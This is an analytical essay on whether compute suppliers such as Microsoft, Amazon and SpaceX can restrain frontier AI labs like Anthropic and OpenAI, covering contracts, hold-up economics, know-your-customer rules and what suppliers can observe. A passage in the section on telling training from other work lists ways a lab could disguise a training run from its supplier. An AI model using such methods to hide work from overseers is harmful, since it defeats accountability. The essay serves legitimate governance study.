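# Whether Renting Computing Power Gave Outsiders Leverage Over Frontier AI Labs

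## The claim being tested, and who rents compute from whom

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. To train a model and run it for customers, a lab needs compute, meaning very large numbers of specialised chips and the electricity and networking that let them work together. Google DeepMind uses its parent company's compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented theirs from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, and more recently from a rival, SpaceX. Both have begun to look beyond ordinary cloud contracts, towards owning data centres or leasing whole sites for long periods, and some people worry that society loses a check on the labs when they make this move.

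The strongest version of the worry is that once a lab owns its data centres, no other company can restrain it by refusing to supply computing power. A lab needs chips both to train its next model and to sell the use of its last one. If it rents those chips and sets out to do something reckless, such as releasing a model it knows it cannot control, the company renting them out could refuse to keep serving it. The lab would then have to stop or find a great many chips elsewhere. The refusal might never have to happen, since a lab that expected it would behave better beforehand. Leverage here means the ability to change what a lab does by credibly threatening to withhold something it needs.

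Parts of this are hard to dispute. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in October 2026 that its work on frontier models "depends on our access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", a line that Forlini quotes in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Chips also lend themselves to refusal in a way that other ingredients of AI do not. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, describe computing hardware as detectable, excludable and quantifiable: an outsider can find it, its owner can keep someone else from using it, and either can count it. And few companies have much of it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the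 industry, and "hyperscaler" is the trade's word for the companies with the largest data centres.)

Policy researchers have made a related argument for some years. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require compute suppliers to verify who their largest customers are, keep records on them and report the high-risk ones. Heim and colleagues widened the proposal to four roles for a supplier: securing the lab's models against theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules by restricting access to compute. Both papers are recommendations, and the leverage they describe depends on a government creating these duties. The worry about labs leaving the cloud assumes that the leverage already existed.

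### Renting a server, leasing a site, owning the lot

A frontier lab's compute can be measured in H100-equivalents or in megawatts. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts OpenAI's disclosed electrical capacity to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025. Megawatts are useful because power limits how many chips a building can run. Colossus 1, a data centre that SpaceX owns, has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and uses over 300 megawatts.

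The most familiar way to get compute is to rent servers over a network, which US regulators call infrastructure as a service. The supplier owns the building and the chips, keeps the chips powered and cooled, and controls the accounts customers use to log in. The customer brings its own code and data. Refusing a customer is physically easy because the supplier only has to close the account.

The word "server" is a little misleading at a lab's scale. Axios reported in *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* that Anthropic took the entire capacity of Colossus 1 in May 2026, which made it the only customer there. On paper Anthropic is still a cloud customer, because SpaceX's prospectus records their arrangement, which covers two clusters of machines, as a cloud services agreement, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the finance newsletter capefearadvisors.

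Rental terms also vary in length, which affects the price. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026 and told investors that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year commitments, as Rijo reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). So a lab that needs chips quickly can sometimes get them, but at a higher price.

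A lab can instead lease a whole data centre. In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio (Deutscher, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, 2026). SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, will build, own and operate the site. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028. The full lease covers about 8,000 megawatts for computing, roughly twenty-five times the power of Colossus 1.

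In a deal of this sort, the landlord provides what SB Energy (2026) calls "land, power, and shell", meaning a site with an electricity supply and a building ready for machines. Other parties supply the rest. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* describes how the work is divided in Ohio. Nvidia supplies all the computing equipment and backs much of the construction with its credit, a local utility extends the transmission lines, and the US Department of Energy is involved in the real estate.

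Anthropic has split its leasing further, renting data center capacity and chips from different companies. It has a 20-year lease on about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus owned by the developer TeraWulf, while a separate financing company has bought Google-designed chips and leases them to the lab, capefearadvisors reports. Anthropic's equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom last five years, while some of its agreements for power and buildings last twenty, Global Data Center Hub notes in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

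Under a cloud contract, one company can turn everything off, but a site lease divides that control. The landlord controls the building, the utility controls the power line, and the chip lessor controls the machines, and each would have to act under its own contract. A landlord that wants a tenant out has to follow the terms of the lease, which is slower than closing an account, though SB Energy, as operator of the Ohio campus, will presumably have its own staff running the power and cooling.

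A lab that owns its compute buys the chips and the building and runs them itself. It still needs electricity and, every few years, new chips, but no supplier controls its access to the machines it already has. Self-provisioning here includes both this arrangement and leasing a facility that the lab runs directly, instead of buying a cloud service. The Ohio campus does not fit neatly into either self-provisioning or cloud service, because OpenAI will be the sole tenant of a site that someone else operates. Framing the worry as a choice between renting and owning leaves out arrangements like this one, which now include some of the largest projects.

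### Where each lab stood in late 2026

| Lab | Where most of its compute comes from | Other companies involved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rents | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon as suppliers; SB Energy as future landlord |
| Anthropic | Rents | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX as suppliers |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent, Google, owns it | Google rents to Anthropic and other cloud customers, and rents some capacity from SpaceX |
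| xAI | Its parent, SpaceX, owns it | SpaceX rents to Anthropic and Google |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. Epoch AI names Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Amazon now supplies both labs, according to a weaker source, AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), which is a tally of signed contracts on an investors' news feed. Anthropic's accounts show the same dependence on suppliers. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $482 million on property and equipment and $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Global Data Center Hub.

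Neither lab has stopped renting. In November 2026 OpenAI rented 457 megawatts of capacity for six years from TensorWave, a smaller supplier that uses chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD, as Dina reports in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026). Anthropic expects data centres set up for its own use to provide a growing share of its compute, but its cloud contracts continue for years.

Google, the clearest owner, holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, around a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. That is about three times OpenAI's figure, but DeepMind gets only part of it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Google divides its chips among DeepMind, the rest of the company and outside cloud customers. DeepMind's share is uncertain. Meta, which also has a frontier lab, presumably relies mostly on its own chips too, but it has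 signed deals to rent more.

Elon Musk's lab xAI owned most of the compute it used, the only independent lab of any size to do so, until SpaceX, another of his companies, acquired it. SpaceX then began renting capacity to outsiders, including Anthropic and Google, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* records. xAI kept using a second data centre, Colossus 2. An analyst quoted by Axios said the change came about because Colossus 1 had more capacity than the users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, ever needed. A lab's parent company can therefore become a supplier to that lab's competitors, and Google, which has more compute than anyone, both rents compute from others and rents out its own.

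### Suppliers that are also investors, competitors and customers

Few of the companies that rent compute to AI labs are only suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to Anthropic, and all three have also invested in it, compete with it in selling AI and buy its models for their own use. Forlini reports that Anthropic, in its prospectus, calls these relationships "multifaceted and complex" and warns investors that the three might put their own need for chips first or learn things about its business that help them compete.

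The investments need not bring formal control. Anthropic has a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, held by "primarily strategic business partners", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The cloud companies are presumably among them. If so, they have money at stake in Anthropic but no vote to direct it, and any influence they have must come from something else, such as supplying its computing power.

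Microsoft rents compute to OpenAI and also runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud for its own customers. Since the two companies renegotiated their deal in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from those customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. For OpenAI's lease in Ohio, Nvidia sells the chips, backs the credit of the landlord, SB Energy, and is buying a $1.5 billion stake in it. Deutscher writes that Nvidia has reportedly also agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant can be found.

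These roles give a supplier conflicting incentives. An investor that cuts off a lab damages its own holding, and a customer that does so may lose models its products rely on. A competitor might gain from a rival's trouble, and could cite safety as the reason for refusing even if its motive was commercial. Anyone who hopes that suppliers will restrain labs has to consider which of these interests would prevail, and how an observer could tell a principled refusal from a commercial one. Personal hostility seems to matter less than one might expect. Musk publicly called Anthropic "misanthropic" in February 2026 but was renting it a whole data centre by May.

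### Three kinds of outsider

Here, an outsider is anyone outside a lab who wants to change its conduct. People who raise the worry tend to group several kinds of outsider together as "society", but these outsiders would use a supplier in quite different ways.

The supplier itself is one such outsider. Its managers might decide on their own that a customer had gone too far, and stop serving it. They would need no new law if their contract allowed it. Heim and colleagues note that a supplier could restrict access to enforce its own terms of service as well as a regulator's rules. All the conflicts of interest just described bear directly on this kind of outsider, because the supplier itself makes the decision.

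A government can also act through the supplier. The supplier's opinion of the lab then hardly matters, because the supplier is legally required to comply, much as aviation rules oblige an airline to turn away certain passengers. A government could give its orders directly to the lab, but Heim and colleagues offer three reasons to go through the supplier as well. Regulators otherwise rely heavily on what labs report about themselves, suppliers already hold independent records of usage, and one supplier typically serves several labs. Acting through suppliers may also extend a government's reach abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Yi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and argues that American operators give Washington leverage over chips already installed in other countries, which export controls can no longer stop at the border.

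*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sharply disagrees with *Governing Through the Cloud* about whether a government should want this kind of leverage. It grants that compute rules can serve some narrow domestic aims, but holds that they are unsuitable as a general system for overseeing frontier AI and that denying compute to the domestic economy would be senseless. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports another objection, which is that capable models with freely downloadable weights can run almost anywhere, so a handful of cloud companies no longer control who uses AI. This is a serious problem for policing the use of AI in general, but less so for restraining a frontier lab, which still needs a vast number of chips to train its next model.

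Heim and colleagues insist that a company should not escape the rules by classing its compute as internal, and they would apply the same duties to firms that run their own data centres. Under such a law, a government could still regulate a lab that stopped renting, whereas a supplier whose only leverage was a contract would lose it when the contract ended.

The remaining outsiders are the public, including the supplier's own employees. They have no contract with the lab and no legal power over it, but they may be able to make the supplier press the lab by embarrassing the supplier, taking their business elsewhere or refusing to do the work. The hope is that a supplier with millions of other customers and a large staff has more to lose from a scandal than the lab does. Research on compute governance gives little help in judging whether this works. *Governing Through the Cloud* assigns roles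 to the lab, the supplier and the regulator, but none to protesters or staff, so the evidence has to come from what happened when people tried.

Each kind of outsider needs a separate test, because the success or failure of one is weak evidence about the others. A cloud company that would never choose to turn away a large customer might do so immediately if a court ordered it, and the same company might ignore a year of protest from its engineers.

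## What a supplier would need in order to have leverage

Anyone who hopes to restrain a lab through its supplier needs the supplier to be able to refuse. Legal scholars call a company in that position a gatekeeper. The law professor Reinier Kraakman defined gatekeepers in the 1980s as private parties who could prevent corporate misconduct "by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers", as Zi (2020) recounts in *Comparative Perspectives on Gatekeeper Regulation under Chinese Securities Law*. An accountant who won't sign off a company's books is the standard case. A company that rents out compute could do the same job if four things were true:

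1. It knows what the lab is doing.
2. It has the right to act on that knowledge, under its contract or the law.
3. It can bear the cost of acting.
4. The lab cannot quickly get the same compute elsewhere.

### Dependence and hold-up

The conditions about cost and alternatives rest on an idea from sociology. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) argued that power belongs to a relationship rather than to either party alone, and that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B depends on A more when it wants what A controls more, and less when it can more easily get the same thing elsewhere, after counting the cost of switching.

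Every frontier lab badly wants compute, so how much each depends on its supplier varies mostly with its outside options, meaning what it would have if the deal ended. A lab with one supplier depends on it heavily when every other data centre is full, but much less when a second supplier has chips to spare.

A lab and its supplier usually depend on each other. The supplier wants rent, so it depends on the lab to the extent that no other tenant would pay as much. Emerson insisted that equal dependence does not cancel out, because each side can still do the other great harm. He also expected the weaker side to look for other partners, as a lab does when it signs with a second and third supplier. An outsider would have more leverage over the lab if the suppliers acted together or a law bound them all, because the lab could not then escape the pressure by switching suppliers.

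Economists describe a similar problem, called hold-up, in which one side uses the other's lack of alternatives to change a deal they have already made. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the hypothetical example of a publisher who rents a printing press for $5,500 a day. Only one other publisher wants the press, and it would pay at most $3,500 a day. Once the owner has installed the press, the first publisher can plead hard times and cut its payment to just over $3,500. The owner's best option is to accept, so the publisher gains almost $2,000 a day.

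A newspaper loses a lot from even a brief stoppage, so the owner of the press could also threaten to remove it unless the publisher pays more. Klein and colleagues judged that threat believable even though carrying it out would be illegal. The right to act is therefore the least strict of the four conditions, because a supplier without it could still break its contract and pay damages.

They also noticed that newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers generally do not. A newspaper can't wait for a press in another city the way a book can. For an AI lab, serving customers is like printing a newspaper, since users notice an outage within minutes. Training a model is closer to printing a book, although a lab that waits may fall behind its rivals.

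*Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson's Nobel lecture (2009), describes how two companies come to depend on each other. Many bidders may compete before a contract is signed. If one side then invests in something that would lose value in any other use, the competition narrows to the two companies. In the extreme case, which economists call bilateral monopoly, there is only one possible buyer and one possible seller. Where the assets are generic, either side can walk away, and an ordinary market contract is enough.

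Rented compute falls somewhere in between. An Nvidia chip will run almost anyone's model, so a supplier that loses a tenant can offer the chip to the next one. A 300-megawatt site is harder to refill because few tenants can use that much capacity at once. A lab that loses its supplier has a similar problem, since it can find a few thousand chips far more easily than 200,000.

The hold-up literature is mostly about price, but Emerson deliberately defined power more broadly, as the resistance one side can overcome in the other on any subject. By that definition, a supplier strong enough to raise a lab's rent could in principle demand that it delay a release instead.

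### When a threat would work

Suppose a supplier tells a lab to drop a planned release or lose its chips. The lab yields if

*its loss from losing the supply* > *its cost of complying*.

The threat is believable if

*the supplier's cost of carrying it out* < *the supplier's cost of doing nothing*.

The lab's decision depends on both how much it would lose if the supplier carried out its threat and how likely it thinks the supplier is to do so. If it sees a one-in-ten chance, it will weigh only a tenth of the loss against what it would give up by complying.

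Most of the difficulty concerns what the supplier would lose by doing nothing. It could face fines and lawsuits, lose staff and customers, and bear a share of the damage from the release. That share is probably small, because if a lab releases a model it cannot control, most of the harm falls on people who own no part of the supplier. A company that considers only its own finances will ignore that harm.

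Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, separated two things that people call threats. In one, a person announces what he would do anyway. In the other, he threatens something he would regret doing, so he has to bind himself beforehand, for example by staking his reputation on following through or signing a contract with a third party. Having less freedom can make a negotiator stronger. In Schelling's example, American officials bargain better with foreign governments when Congress has already fixed their position by law.

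A government can make a supplier's threat to cut off a dangerous lab believable by fining the supplier for continuing to serve it. The supplier can then truthfully tell the lab that it has no choice. Protesters try to apply similar pressure by embarrassing the supplier. A supplier acting alone could stake its reputation on carrying out the threat, but this is awkward for a cloud company because cutting off a reckless customer might impress regulators while making other customers wonder whether they are next.

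### An illustrative calculation

A rough example shows how the two sides' losses compare, though it doesn't estimate what would happen between any two real companies. The rent is $1.25 billion a month and either side can leave on three months' notice, as in Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, according to the prospectus passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Each dollar of compute brings the lab two dollars of revenue, a little below the ratio that Anthropic gave investors, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The other two figures are assumptions: the lab needs six months to replace the capacity, and the site stands empty for two months after the lab leaves.

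The lab starts looking for new capacity on the day it receives notice and takes six months to get it. It keeps its old chips for the first three months and has no replacement for the last three. In each of those last three months it loses $2.5 billion of revenue and saves $1.25 billion of rent, so its net loss is $3.75 billion. The supplier forgoes two months' rent, or $2.5 billion.

In general terms:

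*lab's loss* = monthly rent × (revenue per dollar of compute − 1) × (months to replace − months of notice)

*supplier's loss* = monthly rent × months empty

On these figures, if the lab believes the threat, it should accept any demand that would cost it less than $3.75 billion. That might well include a short delay to a release, but probably not abandoning its best model. The lab should believe the threat, though, only if the supplier expects to lose more than $2.5 billion by doing nothing. A very large fine could cause a loss that size, but a week of bad press seems unlikely to.

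The rent affects the size of both sides' losses but not their ratio. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic's October filing shows rent of about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery and no notice before January 2027. At that rent, with everything else unchanged, the lab would lose $9.3 billion and the supplier $6.2 billion, the same ratio as before.

A supplier's leverage depends heavily on how much notice it must give. If it must give six months, the lab moves out just as its new capacity arrives and loses nothing, so the threat of cutting it off is worthless. If the supplier can suspend service overnight, the lab goes without computing power for six months and loses $7.5 billion. But the supplier also loses its head start in finding a new tenant, so its site would be empty for five months instead of two, at a cost of $6.25 billion.

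The result also depends on how much revenue the lab earns from each dollar of compute. If it earned $1.50, its loss would fall to about $1.9 billion, less than the supplier's. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on serving its customers. A lab with that balance could move chips from research to customers and keep most of its revenue, but its next model would be delayed. The cost of that delay is unknown, and in a close race it could exceed the lost revenue.

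Now suppose another tenant is ready to pay $1.5 billion a month from the day the lab leaves. The supplier would gain $250 million a month by carrying out its threat, so the threat is entirely believable. The lab would still lose $3.75 billion if it had to leave.

The obvious demand, though, is higher rent. The supplier can tell the lab to match the $1.5 billion, and the lab will probably agree, since replacement capacity would presumably cost it the higher price too. The supplier could keep raising the rent until the lab would rather leave and take its $3.75 billion loss. Any safety demand would reduce the rent the supplier could get. If delaying a release would cost the lab $1 billion, a supplier that insists on the delay can get $1 billion less in rent, so it would be paying for the delay out of its own profits.

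Klein and colleagues expected a printing press owner who wanted more money to claim breakdowns or high maintenance costs, because such excuses are hard to disprove. A compute supplier could similarly cite safety concerns as an excuse to charge more.

SpaceX has had some prospect of finding other tenants. The start-up Reflection AI agreed to pay it $150 million a month, though covering $1.25 billion a month would take more than eight such customers (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). Google pays $920 million a month, and Elon Musk said in November 2026 that Google wanted more (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). Taking the site back for its own models looks like a poorer fallback, because SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*).

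### Why a lack of cutoffs proves little

A cutoff happens when a supplier suspends or ends service because of a customer's conduct. The number of cutoffs is a misleading measure of leverage because a supplier never has to carry out a threat that works. Schelling observed that the more certain the punishment is, the less likely anyone is to have to inflict it, so a supplier with overwhelming leverage might go for decades without cutting anyone off.

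Scholars of economic sanctions ran into this problem when, for years, they judged sanctions mostly by the cases in which a government imposed them, and concluded that sanctions rarely work. In only five of the 116 cases in their standard collection did the government stop at a threat. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, examined 195 cases in which the United States had threatened or imposed sanctions over trade, labour standards or the environment. In 69% of these cases, it never imposed sanctions. It won significant concessions in 66.7% of the cases without sanctions, compared with 41.7% of the cases with them. The gap was widest for labour standards, where threats alone succeeded in 15 of 26 cases and imposed sanctions in none of seven.

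Drezner could count the threats because American law makes officials issue them through a formal process. Cloud companies face no similar requirement. An executive can threaten a customer in a phone call, and if the customer gives in, both have reasons to keep quiet about it.

There is some doubt about why threats succeed. In *Talking to the Hand*, Morgan and Kobayashi (2021) accept that they often do, but tested whether governments weigh each other's costs as bargaining models assume. If they do, threats should succeed more often when sanctions would cost the threatening government little, and when that government cares more about the issue. Morgan and Kobayashi found no support for these predictions, and governments seemed to pay very little attention to each other. That is a reason to be careful with the two inequalities above, which describe how a rational lab would respond. A real lab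 might give in or refuse without working out what the supplier stands to lose.

Silence can hide successful threats, but as Drezner concedes, a government may also say nothing because it expects a threat to fail. A supplier with no leverage and one with perfect leverage would both have a record free of cutoffs, so silence alone doesn't show that suppliers restrain labs behind the scenes. A very long silence is some evidence that suppliers rarely make threats. People misjudge each other, so if threats were common, some would fail and end in a cutoff or a public quarrel.

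Better evidence would start with a documented threat, perhaps in emails released through a lawsuit or in a former executive's account. It would be stronger if the lab then made a concession about its conduct rather than its bill. Changes that a lab makes in anticipation are the hardest to find, because there is no threat to document. The clearest evidence of them would be an internal document showing that a lab dropped a plan because its supplier would object. It would also be informative if a lab behaved more cautiously on a strict supplier's machines than on a lenient one's. But if a supplier openly objects to what a lab is doing, and the lab carries on and keeps its chips, the supplier probably had little leverage on that question.

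A lab's decision to build its own data centres doesn't by itself show that it feared a cutoff. It might also have built them because it feared a rent increase or had calculated that owning was cheaper.

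## What a supplier can see of a lab's work

A supplier that wants to restrain a lab has to know what the lab is doing. Most of what it knows comes from billing the customer, keeping the machines working and catching fraud. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial suppliers in late 2023 and early 2024, and read the privacy policies of large and small ones, to find out what information they collect. They found that suppliers hold a lot of information about the customer and the machines, but very little about the model.

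### From the order form to the model weights

A supplier has the customer's company name, billing address and bank details from the start, and it later records the internet addresses from which the customer's staff log in. A determined fraudster can fake much of this, but a frontier lab's identity is rarely in doubt, because an order for thousands of chips usually goes through a sales team that wants to know the customer can pay.

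A lab's order reveals something about its plans, because the lab has to specify which chips it wants, how many, and how the supplier should connect them. A request for tens of thousands of AI chips with very fast links between them suggests that the lab intends to train a large model. Once the machines are running, the supplier counts chip-hours for the bill (one chip-hour is one chip rented for one hour), so the lab can hardly falsify the number.

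The supplier also measures electricity use and the traffic between servers, mainly to spot faults. Some suppliers read counters inside each server, which record how hard the chips are working and how fast data moves through their memory. A customer can limit this by renting "bare metal" servers, on which it installs and runs all the software itself. The supplier still controls the network and the power supply, so it can take readings from those.

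The lab's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) all sit on the supplier's machines, but the supplier doesn't normally look at them. Under the usual terms of service, it opens customer data only with permission, to keep its machines working, or when the law requires it. Some chips also have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) reviewed twenty ways of overseeing AI hardware and reported that this protection did not yet work for jobs that span several AI chips. Frontier training runs span thousands, so the supplier's promise to the customer probably does more than any technical obstacle to keep it from inspecting them.

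### Four roles for a supplier

Heim and colleagues wanted governments to build on the information suppliers already have. When they assessed their four proposed roles in 2024, they were optimistic about records but much less so about the contents of a lab's work.

| Role | What the supplier would do | What it could already do |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect the lab's models and data from theft | Stop opportunistic thieves, but not expert, state-backed hackers |
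| Record keeper | Store who rented what, and for how long | Nearly all of it, since billing requires the same records |
| Verifier | Check what a lab says about its work | Probably confirm identity, size and broad type of work, but not code, data or safety tests |
| Enforcer | Restrict or end a lab's access | Close an account, but not single out one model |

Verifying takes more effort than keeping records because the supplier has to compare what the lab says with what the rented machines are doing. Suppose the law requires labs to notify the government before a large training run, and a lab says it is training only several small models. The supplier could check that statement against the lab's usage and report a mismatch without opening the lab's files.

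A supplier can stop a particular job, but it cannot tell which model the job is running without looking inside. If a new model worries the supplier, its only reliable remedy is to cut off all the computing power it rents to the lab, which would also interrupt the older models that other businesses use. A cutoff that broad would cost the supplier more rent, so the lab has less reason to believe the threat.

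### Counting operations

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the supplier would convert each customer's chip-hours into a total number of arithmetic operations, and the government would set a threshold for that total. The threshold would start at roughly the amount used to train the leading models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and the government would revise it as training methods improved. There would be warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold would have to complete checks on its owners, its directors and the general purpose of its work, or lose access. The scheme would cover American labs, unlike the rule on identifying foreign customers that the US Commerce Department proposed in early 2024.

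The conversion is simple:

*total operations* = chips × seconds × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job actually achieves, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Heim and colleagues give an example in which about 60,000 Nvidia H100s run for 90 days at 34% utilisation and perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order that is no longer in force. They don't state a chip speed, but their figures imply about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The calculation then runs as follows:

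- 60,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 129.6 million chip-hours
- 129.6 million chip-hours × 3,600 = 4.67 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds
- 4.67 × 10¹¹ × 6.3 × 10¹⁴ = 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations at peak speed
- 2.9 × 10²⁶ × 0.34 = 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations performed

The supplier takes the chip-hours from its invoices and the speed from the chip's specifications. It has to measure or guess the utilisation. If it can do neither, it knows only that the total was at most 2.9 × 10²⁶. If the lab used the chips steadily, the two warnings would come on days 45 and 72.

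Even an exact total of the compute a lab used includes all its experiments and abandoned attempts as well as the final training run. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model could take two to four times as much compute as the final training run alone.

At the same speed and utilisation, 220,000 chips, about as many as Anthropic rents at Colossus 1, would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 25 days, or about fifteen times a year. SpaceX would have learned nothing from this that it didn't know when it signed the contract. That is consistent with the scheme's purpose, which was to pick out the few frontier developers from a supplier's many customers. Egan and Heim expected most customers to fall far below the threshold or far above it. But identifying frontier developers doesn't help an outsider who already knows that it wants to restrain Anthropic or OpenAI.

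### Telling training from other work

A supplier cannot tell from a count of operations whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions, but it can try to infer this from the pattern of activity. Researchers call this workload classification. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks. The chips exchange data with one another in regular patterns and send little to the internet. A system that serves customers must communicate constantly with the outside world, and demand for it presumably rises and falls during the day. Heim and colleagues suggest that suppliers ask large customers to declare what they are running, check the declaration with software, and follow up when the result is inconclusive.

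Both they and Ansari give an accuracy figure of 95%. It comes from a 2022 study that sorted AI workloads across ten model designs, using records of more than 3,000 jobs on a computing cluster at MIT. The result is encouraging, but the conditions were easy. Researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, with more uniform software and data than real customers would use, and they tested few types and sizes of machine. An error rate of one in twenty may also be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

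In his 2026 review, Ansari judges that suppliers could use workload classification now with customers who cooperate. He found no systematic test of its accuracy against customers who disguise their work. Electricity readings are weaker evidence on their own, because a climate simulation or a financial model can also draw a lot of power for a long time. Nobody has published a false alarm rate for detecting training from electricity readings.

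A customer could disguise a training run by using unusual number formats, altering its network traffic or leaving its chips partly idle. These methods all waste compute, and Heim and colleagues think the waste might deter a customer whose run costs tens of millions of dollars. A frontier lab doesn't need to hide that it trains models, but it might want to hide which run will produce its next major model. That may take no effort if the same site also runs experiments and serves customers.

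A lab can also hide a training run by splitting it across suppliers. A supplier can easily add up what a customer does across its own data centres, but it cannot see what that customer does in a competitor's. Heim and colleagues doubted that many labs could do this, because a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. They reasoned that a lab trying to stay below a threshold set just above current models would need more than ten suppliers, and few companies have enough chips. Ansari is less confident of this, because newer training methods need much less communication between machines. Start-ups have used these methods to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, and it is unclear whether the methods can keep up with the largest training runs.

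For these labs, buying from several suppliers may limit what each supplier can see more than evasion does. Each of Anthropic's four suppliers sees only its own share of the work. To work out the total, they would have to exchange information about a customer they all compete for, which antitrust law may restrict. Egan and Heim asked the US government for guidance on this and suggested a cryptographic technique that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

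### What size reveals about danger

Even a supplier that correctly concludes that a lab is two months into its largest training run yet would still not know what the model will be able to do, whether the lab has tested it for dangerous abilities, what the tests found, or which safeguards the lab plans to add. The supplier would need access to code or data even to confirm that the lab ran a particular test. A lab might one day use a trusted execution environment to prove that it ran a test without revealing the model, but Ansari classifies this as still needing research.

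Training size has also become a poorer guide to a model's abilities. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe several ways a developer can increase a model's abilities after training, including letting it use more compute on each question, connecting it to tools, and giving it restricted information such as classified data. In one of their examples, a new method of using more compute on each answer made a small model about as good as a much larger OpenAI reasoning model. In another, Google gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and the resulting system, Big Sleep, was the first of its kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw in software. A supplier would see extra computing per question only as heavier use, and it would probably not notice a new debugger.

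*Beyond Training* illustrates how a threshold based on training compute could miss a capable model. An ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. A supplier that counted only training operations would then record a hundredth as many for the same ability.

Defenders of compute thresholds reasonably reply that the amount of compute can be useful without measuring danger, as long as it helps inspectors decide where to look. Egan and Heim treat it as a prompt for further checks, and Heim and colleagues compare such checks to selective tax audits. Even *Beyond Training* accepts training thresholds as a first screen.

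This reply works best for a government that has inspectors and the power to demand answers. A supplier acting alone can ask a lab to explain a large training run, but the lab can decline unless its contract says otherwise. The supplier also can't investigate every crossing of a threshold that a frontier lab crosses every month. A sudden increase would be more informative. Egan and Heim suggest that suppliers might have to report requests for much more compute than today's leading models needed. A supplier would often receive such a request well before training began, because it would have to find the chips and electricity.

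Once a model is on sale, a supplier can learn more about its dangers by testing it as a customer, or by reading the lab's published test results, than by studying chip-hours. Neither would help with a model that the lab keeps for its own use.

Suppliers can see from a lab's orders how much compute it needs, how soon, and how fast its needs are growing, all of which is commercially valuable. When Anthropic warned investors about what its suppliers might learn, it described the danger as losing business to a better-informed rival.

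A supplier that noticed something alarming might also stay silent. Heim and colleagues warn that when a lab and its supplier have close financial ties, both profit from rapid progress and have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. They recommend extra outside scrutiny in such cases and suggest a whistleblower scheme could help. Anthropic's ties to Amazon, Google and Microsoft would count as close financial ties of this kind.

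## Know-your-customer rules and whom they covered

Banks have to establish who their customers are and report suspicious payments. A know-your-customer rule for compute would put a similar duty on suppliers, so a supplier would have to ask questions even of a lab it had invested in. The United States started work on such a rule in 2021 and published a full draft in 2024, but the draft was aimed at foreign customers. Suppliers had to find out whether a customer was American, and if it was, they had no further duties.

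### From hackers to AI training

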